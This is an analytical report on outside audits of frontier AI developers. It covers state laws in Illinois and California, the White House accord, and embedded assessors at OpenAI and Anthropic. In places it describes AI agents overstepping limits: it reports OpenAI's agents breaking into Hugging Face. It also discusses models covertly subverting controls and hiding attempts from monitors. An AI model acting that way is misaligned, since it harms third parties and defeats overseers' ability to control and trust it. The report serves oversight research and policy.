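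Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from all 12 companies' frameworks would have scored 51%, so many low scores reflect missing commitments that at least one other company had made. But no company defined the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on safeguard failures, such as a cap on the share of attempts to bypass safeguards that succeed.

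The researchers chose an ambitious benchmark, so a low score does not mean a company is reckless. They scored the text of each framework, not what the company does, so a company with sound but undocumented practices would score badly, and a company could score well for defining thresholds even if they were far too high. Some scores depend on personal judgement, although the researchers published their reasons. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

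Because the study scores only the text of each framework, a company would get the same score whether or not it kept its promises. Cohere's framework scored 8%, but Cohere could still receive a perfect compliance report on it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta could release its own without the safeguards that the threshold triggers, and a compliance reviewer would find no violation.

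Comparing developers by their compliance results could favour those that promise least. A developer with three vague promises will probably keep them all, while one with 50 precise promises will almost certainly break a few.

### The case for checking anyway

Some promises are good enough to be worth checking, and developers do break them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published description of its tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Anyone could see that breach, but outsiders need access to the company to find most others.

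The most serious known example comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had weak screening. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It also raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

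The rules Anthropic adopted in 2024 allowed different safeguards for models meant for internal use, safety testing or trusted users, but only with a combination of access controls and monitoring. The feedback platforms appear not to have met this requirement. Sampling flagged conversations from the logs would not have revealed the gap, because the setting had kept the relevant conversations out. A reviewer who listed every route to the models and sent a test message through each would probably have found it. METR was not looking for this kind of failure, because its review of the February Risk Report covered only the section on automated research.

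Compliance reviews may also improve behaviour before they begin. Homewood and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and suggest that staff may tell an outsider things they have not told senior managers. But AI company employees may withhold information if they fear retaliation or would profit from a quick release, and a reviewer who wants to keep the client may be lenient. The paper recommends anonymous interviews and reviewers who sell the company no other services.

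There is less evidence that reviews lead companies to write more testable promises. Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to list the commitments that are too vague to check, which would put pressure on developers to fix them. But when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it made some of its rules more testable and others less so. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls, including completing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In response, Anthropic clarified an ambiguous definition of the deadline and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also replaced some numerical requirements with general ones.

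Anthropic's reasons may well be sound, but the episode shows that a company can respond to a missed target by relaxing it. Doing so is more awkward when an outside reviewer publishes the result, because readers can compare the missed target with the new one.

Published reviews could also matter to competitors. Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' overall risk reduction, and to delay its own development until it does. The promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Much of what Anthropic now knows about rivals' safeguards comes from the rivals. A credible compliance report on OpenAI or Google DeepMind would give Anthropic better evidence that the company has the safeguards it describes.

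## Illinois and California: laws on auditing AI developers

Anthropic's commitment to outside reviews is voluntary, and the company could drop it in the next version of its policy. Illinois now requires the largest AI developers to have a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent requirement in California or New York, the two states that already regulated these companies. Two months after the Illinois act was signed, California passed laws on AI auditors, but they mostly determine who may conduct audits and don't require any developer to commission one.

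### What Illinois requires in a framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

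The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, but lawmakers left most of the substance to the developer.

| Matter the framework must describe | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards, and how much of each |
| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to run |
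| 3. Applying safeguards in response to the results | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| 4. Reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Who reviews them, and what counts as extensive |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Which ones, how often and with what access |
| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update |
| 7. Protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering | How capable a thief the security must stop |
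| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The steps of the response |
| 9. Governing the process internally | Who has authority over whom |
| 10. Managing risks from in-house use, including models that evade oversight | How much risk is acceptable |

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, considers the laws of Illinois, California and New York very similar in scope and substance except for the audit, so one framework can probably work in all three states.

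### Two layers of criteria

The yearly audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (section 10 of the act). The legislature itself set out some of those requirements. An auditor can check whether the framework covers all ten listed matters, whether the developer published a report with each new model, and whether it published and justified every material change to the framework within 30 days.

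Section 10 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which makes the company's promises audit criteria. They also become legal obligations, because the state can penalise a developer for breaking them. If Anthropic still promises in 2028 to publish certain risk analyses within 30 days, an auditor will have to check whether it met that deadline, and the company could be penalised for publishing late.

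The legislature's list requires only a description, so it would probably fail ICAEW's test for vague legal rules. Developers A and B, the strict and lenient companies in the earlier pathogen example, could both satisfy the list because the act lets each company set its own limits.

The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (section 20), though outsiders would care about both. An auditor would examine incidents only as far as the framework's own procedures cover them.

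### What "substantially complied" could mean

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where applicable. Lawmakers defined neither "substantially" nor "material". They also didn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, whereas the EU requires reasonable assurance for audits of online platforms.

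The accounting profession's closest phrase to substantial compliance is "in all material respects", which depends on what would matter to the people who use the report. Suppose a developer keeps 39 of its 40 promises, and the broken one concerns bioweapon classifiers that did not run on one platform for months, as happened at Anthropic. Counting promises gives 97.5% compliance, but an auditor who weighs each promise by the harm it should prevent may conclude that the developer did not substantially comply. Both readings fit the act, but the second fits its purpose better because the report is for the public and the state, who care more about weapons than about the number of promises kept.

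The act also doesn't settle which version of a framework is binding while a change is waiting to be published. Frameworks change often, and a developer has 30 days to publish a material change. If it breaks a rule on the 1st, rewrites the rule on the 5th and publishes the new text on the 30th, the auditor has to decide which version applied on each date. A cautious auditor would hold the developer to the published text until the new one appears, because the duties to comply and to publish apply to the same document.

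### Which standard the auditor would follow

Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Auditors cannot apply those rules literally to a promise about bioweapon safeguards, so the legislature presumably meant something broader.

The natural choice for an accounting firm would be sections 105 and 205 of the AICPA's attestation standards, plus section 315 on compliance with laws and contracts. An international firm could use ISAE 3000. Both sets of standards require suitable criteria, which would give the auditor some leverage. A promise to consult experts "where useful" is too vague to test consistently, so the accountant would have to ask management to define it. If management declined, the accountant could refuse the engagement,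 even though Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor.

A developer could hire a firm that doesn't follow the accounting standards. The act requires competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't require an accounting licence. An AI evaluation organisation could argue that its own methods are best practice, and no body is responsible for deciding whether it is right. A court might have to decide this if the attorney general claimed that a developer's audit did not satisfy the act.

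### Access, independence and publication

Developers must give auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published with redactions. It is unclear whether "materials" includes live systems. An auditor with only documents and logs would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because the faulty setting also turned off the logging. Finding the gap would probably have required sending test messages to the models.

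To protect secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. A leaked description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it, but these restrictions also make the audit harder to check. Accountants have to keep records that would let an experienced colleague follow their reasoning, and peer reviewers rely on those records. An auditor who leaves without notes may later be unable to show why the developer passed.

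Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result of the audit. Shares in the developer would clearly count. The act doesn't make clear whether a large consulting contract would, or whether an auditor may examine controls that it helped design. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice.

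Besides stating whether the developer complied, the auditor's report must give "a detailed assessment" of its internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, name everyone who took part and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The FTC had asked Facebook's assessor to certify that the privacy controls worked, whereas Illinois requires the auditor to report whether the developer complied, so a critical report fits the required format.

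Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The audit clause entitles officials who request the report only to a redacted version, and gives them no clear power to demand an unredacted one. Another clause shields unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers expected the state to obtain some.

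Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. The smallest companies the act covers have $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of their annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 6% under the DSA.

### A thin framework, faithfully followed

Suppose Developer C publishes a three-page framework with a heading for each of the ten matters. C promises extra safeguards for any model that lets a person with no scientific training make a pandemic pathogen without other help. Under the framework, the head of research will choose "appropriate" safeguards, consult outsiders "where useful" and, once a year, review the risks of in-house use. C tests all its models, none crosses the threshold, and the head of research files a one-page review every December.

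An auditor would probably find that C complied. The framework describes an approach to each matter, however briefly, and C kept its promises, so there is no deviation to report. An accountant might make C define "appropriate" and "useful", but C could choose lenient definitions.

The auditor has more discretion when assessing internal controls. It could write that the head of research also runs the release schedule, or that nobody else can stop a launch. Readers would learn from that, unless C managed to redact it. But C would owe no penalty for a weak control it never promised to strengthen, and the auditor has no duty to comment on the threshold.

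If C overclaims, for example by saying that its framework "keeps catastrophic risk low," it might violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements, although the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. C can avoid the problem by claiming less, as the payroll company did when it kept its 30-day deadline and narrowed its assertion.

Developer D, by contrast, makes 60 precise promises and breaks three, which its auditor lists in a public report. If the attorney general treats each as a separate violation, D faces up to $7 million in penalties ($1 million, then $3 million twice). D can reduce that risk next year by rewriting its framework to be more like C's. The act would require D to publish a justification for the change, which might be embarrassing, but it doesn't require the justification to be good.

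So the act makes existing promises more credible but also makes new ones more burdensome. How developers respond will depend on outside pressures, such as those from customers, competitors and other regulators. The bill's sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, described its purpose as "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The audit serves transparency and accountability well, but the legislature let developers decide what level of safety to aim for.

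### California's registered auditors

California enacted its framework requirement before Illinois did, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework much like the one in Illinois. The bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped that requirement to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

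*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the logic of California's SB 53. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and government bodies then verify their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for better-informed rules later. Ziosi and co-authors expect California to need a stronger system for evaluating models, and they write that regulation should not end with SB 53.

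On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to build that system. One of them, AB 1405, forbids anyone to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, starting in 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Checking a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably qualify.

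AB 1405 settles several points that Illinois left open:

- **Standards.** Auditors must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Licensed accountants satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow the AICPA's attestation standards and code of conduct.
- **Independence.** Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they designed for the client. Nobody may audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving a job that involved the subject of the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final text stops them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.
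- **Limits.** The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access.
- **Records.** Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years. A developer that enforced the note-taking restrictions allowed in Illinois could make it hard for one audit to satisfy both states.

The report must also describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, which is the same question as in Illinois. An accountant has to confirm that those standards are suitable criteria before starting, but other registered auditors have no explicit duty to do so.

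### Verification organisations that bring their own tests

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, which the state will designate as "independent verification organizations". The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, as the source of the bill.

In an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have written two sets of standards. Another California Assembly analysis explains that auditors would have used a minimum set to check compliance with California law and a more advanced set to recognise developers that went substantially further. The final version dropped both the commission and its standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant for designation instead submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to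 use. The state must publish criteria for judging applicants and can revoke a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a failure to follow appropriate standards.

In this scheme the assessor sets the criteria, rather than management or the state. A verification organisation could reject Developer B's limit and apply a stricter one. But developers would choose and pay these organisations, so a lenient organisation might win more clients than a strict one. How well the system works will depend on the designation criteria, which the state has not yet published.

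SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit, but it gives them a mild legal incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers writing on Mondaq find the exact meaning unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This puts California between the two sides of the FTC's old dispute over whether a completed assessment should protect a company.

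### From the governor's order to state standards

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up their implementation, citing apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents defeating security measures. He brought the auditor registry forward to 2027, set a deadline of May 1, 2027, for the rules on becoming a verification organisation, and asked for expert advice on changing the law.

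According to Random Lengths News, the experts had to consider four proposals. The first would require developers to host a verification organisation inside their labs for regular audits. The second would require them to build a "kill switch", and the organisation would keep checking that it works. The third would widen the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control over a model. The fourth would require verification of developers' frameworks, public reports and risk assessments "pursuant to standards deemed adequate by an independent verification organization".

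The California proposal would require an outside judgement of whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as a check on compliance. Under Illinois law, an auditor checks whether Developer C followed its three-page framework. Under the California proposal, a verification organisation would first have to identify an adequate standard for frameworks and then compare C's with it. A threshold that only the most extreme model could cross would probably not meet that standard. The weakness is that a private firm, paid by the developer, would decide which standard is adequate.

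In November, the experts published their recommendation that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing and verification would be compulsory during training, development and deployment. Verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

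The panel also addressed the problem of auditors who want to be hired again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The panel recommended licensing auditors and letting the state revoke their licences. It also recommended that lawmakers consider letting officials assign auditors to developers, which would go further than anything in the Illinois act, the DSA or the FTC's orders to Facebook.

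None of this is binding yet. The report does not contain finished standards, and writing a testable limit for, say, help with pathogens will be harder than deciding that the state should set one. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that the governor wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026.

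### New York, the EU and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but not to have them audited.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter requirements for the framework itself. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must justify the risks they accept and send their framework and risk reports to the European Commission. They must also have independent outsiders test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified testers. The code doesn't require a yearly compliance audit, but the Commission can question a developer's reasoning, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has signed the code would find it hard to adopt a three-page framework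 like Developer C's in Illinois, because it would still have to defend a fuller one to the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

| | Who sets the limits on risk | Compulsory outside check | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | The developer, under ten headings | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer |
| California, current law | The developer, under a similar list | None | The developer, if it wants an audit |
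| California, November 2026 recommendations | The state sets a baseline | Continuing tests and verification | Possibly the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | None | Not applicable |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which must justify them to the Commission | Outside model tests, with exceptions | The developer |

Federal law could replace the Illinois audit. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act if state officials designate it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal requirements must include independent audits of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and of its incident reporting, whereas the Illinois audit centres on the framework and leaves out the 72-hour reporting duty. Members of Congress have proposed bills for federal oversight and outside evaluation of frontier models, but Congress had passed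 none of them by early December 2026.

### The arguments over compulsory audits

Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, told a California committee that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", as Citizen Portal reported. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary. The comparison with financial audits supports the case for independent auditors, which California's registry addresses. It is less useful for deciding who should set the criteria, because financial auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write.

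Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called AB 1405 "premature" because objective standards for AI audits did not yet exist, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The accusations about template SOC 2 reports give this argument some weight, because they arose even though those assessors had published criteria and a licensing system. But the argument would justify waiting indefinitely, since few organisations will pay to develop audit standards without demand for audits. Stablecoin criteria, for example, appeared after issuers had been publishing reserve reports for years.

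Some companies are more worried about having to follow many different rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as part of a growing patchwork of state laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the common core of the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". That core is fairly comfortable for developers because it consists largely of frameworks they write themselves.

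The Chamber's objection applies more strongly to Illinois, which requires the audits but has neither a registry nor designated standards. California's timetable may help a little. If the state meets its May 2027 deadline, it will have published criteria for verification organisations before the first Illinois audits begin, and Illinois auditors could cite those organisations' methods as "best practices". The Illinois act doesn't require them to, and developers will choose the auditors.

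## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic and the White House accord

Illinois developers don't need their first audit until 2028, but six AI companies have told the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The arrangement is voluntary, and each company decides what its auditor will check. OpenAI and Anthropic had already started bringing in outside assessors, on terms that vary by assessor.

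### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

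1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

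The third layer concerns operating effectiveness, meaning whether a control works as the company intended. If a company builds a monitor to catch only a model's crudest attempts to break into other systems, and it catches those but misses everything subtler, the monitor is operating as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the company should have intended more.

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

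| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

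A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards. An accountant could not accept an assurance engagement that early, because ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to establish first that the criteria are suitable. The accountant could start with preparatory work and decide in February whether the standards are precise enough to test. Hiring early lets the auditor object to vague wording in a draft before the company adopts it, but an auditor that drafts the standards would later be checking its own work.

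The White House described the commitment as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to CNA (2026), so each company will develop its own criteria. The companies also promised in September to meet and develop common standards, but they have set no date for finishing them.

The auditor's job also changed between the two documents. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, the companies form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is the job of the first layer of controls. An auditor who monitored the models every day would become one of the controls, and someone else would have to audit that control. The phrase may only be loose drafting, but it is the latest official description of the auditor's job.

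The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications, independence rules or testing methods for the auditor, does not require publication, and gives the government no role in choosing or approving the firm. Because the signatories wrote "auditor or evaluator", an accounting firm, a consultancy or a research lab could fill the role. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the work. A signed contract seems to be enough to meet the December deadline, and the board committee could hold its January meeting before the auditor has tested anything.

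Stricter rules could follow, since the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on October 4, which would be around February 1.

### OpenAI's four assessors

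OpenAI may think it has already met its auditor commitment. On November 16 it announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the work supports its commitments under the accord.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

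| Assessor | What it assesses | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, with its training and monitoring records |
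| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests, their results and supporting documents |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own analysis platform |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, for disclosing conflicts of interest and for "cool off periods".

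Apollo Research has disclosed the most about its terms. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four areas: training, testing, in-house use, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting controls. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Similarly, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redaction affects what readers can check.

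Apollo has less freedom to report what employees tell it. It can use information from a conversation in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", which could confuse accountants, because here the company under review does the attesting. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it could report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

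These terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with pre-release testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything, and the contract terms were themselves confidential, so a tester could not tell readers what it had agreed to without permission. Apollo calls its new right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

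Some assessors will publish less. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

### Opinion, test report or research

OpenAI and each assessor agreed on the scope. OpenAI had published its preferred areas in September, but Apollo was already working on covert misbehaviour and had proposed this kind of evaluation itself. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR sets its own priorities within the one training run that OpenAI agreed to let it examine.

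This arrangement is almost the reverse of a SOC 2 examination, where outsiders write the criteria and management picks the controls that the assessor tests. Here management limits what the assessor may look at, and the assessor decides how to test it and what the results mean. Apollo's four claims also describe how models behave, whereas a SOC 2 control describes what staff do. If a model tried to disable a safeguard, OpenAI could not make the claim true by loosening a policy, as the clinics' records host could by loosening its limit of 80.

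None of the four engagements looks like an assurance engagement in the accounting sense. OpenAI and the assessors have not announced a level of assurance, a professional standard or a threshold for a material error. Apollo's work is closest, because it starts from claims and ends with conclusions about them, but "test report" describes it better. METR is running an open-ended investigation. Transluce's review resembles an adequacy review, but it covers OpenAI's tests rather than its safety framework. Goodfire is doing research for a client, and thezvi writes that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work".

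He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance review would. The work fits the accord only loosely. Apollo's fourth area and METR's planned second assessment concern detection, which the accord's auditor is meant to examine, but OpenAI has not announced a check on whether its internal controls as a whole work as intended.

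A claim that something did not happen is hard to support because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one, while a single genuine case refutes the claim. Let s be the chance that the assessor's search catches any one attempt by a model to subvert its controls. If the records contain k attempts, the search misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k.

| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance of finding nothing if there were 3 attempts | Most attempts compatible with a clean search |
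|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 20% | 51% | 13 |

The last column uses the same 5% cut-off as the earlier sample calculations. The formula assumes that the search has an independent chance of finding each attempt, but if a model hid every attempt in the same way, the search could miss them all. An assessor can estimate s by planting known examples in the records and counting how many the search finds, so a reader of Apollo's report should look for such an estimate.

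### Complaints about access

Many safety researchers think the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably stay silent.

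Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' announcements support most of its account. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals involved sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and he worries that the dismissals will make remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

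OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". No outside standard exists, but Altman had set a benchmark by comparing the assessors' access to an employee's, and an employee who could not read Slack and needed clearance to talk to most colleagues would have trouble doing the job.

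More access would not solve everything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, then investigated on site for six days in all. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A team with an employee's access to every log would have even more material to analyse.

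### Accenture at Anthropic and who pays

Anthropic went first, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12 to embed evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes evaluating models, attacking them to expose flaws, and testing safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" and says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a developer keeps its safety commitments. Such verification would amount to a compliance review, which OpenAI's four agreements lack.

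Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes the details as still being worked out. The agreement isn't exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

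On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about such arrangements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions. No frontier AI company should own or control an evaluator or have other major business with it, and the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings.

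Anthropic's fee would be acceptable under the letter, because the researchers object only to contingent payment. The second condition is harder for Accenture to meet, because it helps businesses adopt AI and formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. An unfavorable report on Claude could damage products that Accenture sells. Accounting firms face a similar conflict when they sell consulting to audit clients, and their independence rules restrict such sales. No such rules bind an AI evaluator unless it is also an accounting firm or a state law covers the work.

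METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and was in talks to join Anthropic's programme at its own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It is reasonable for METR to disclose those ties, but they don't explain why its recent work on Anthropic was so critical.

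OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. Its 2025 terms bar payment that depends on results, but assessors still have an incentive to be hired again. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying one assessor, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might one day be sold to its client is not ideal.

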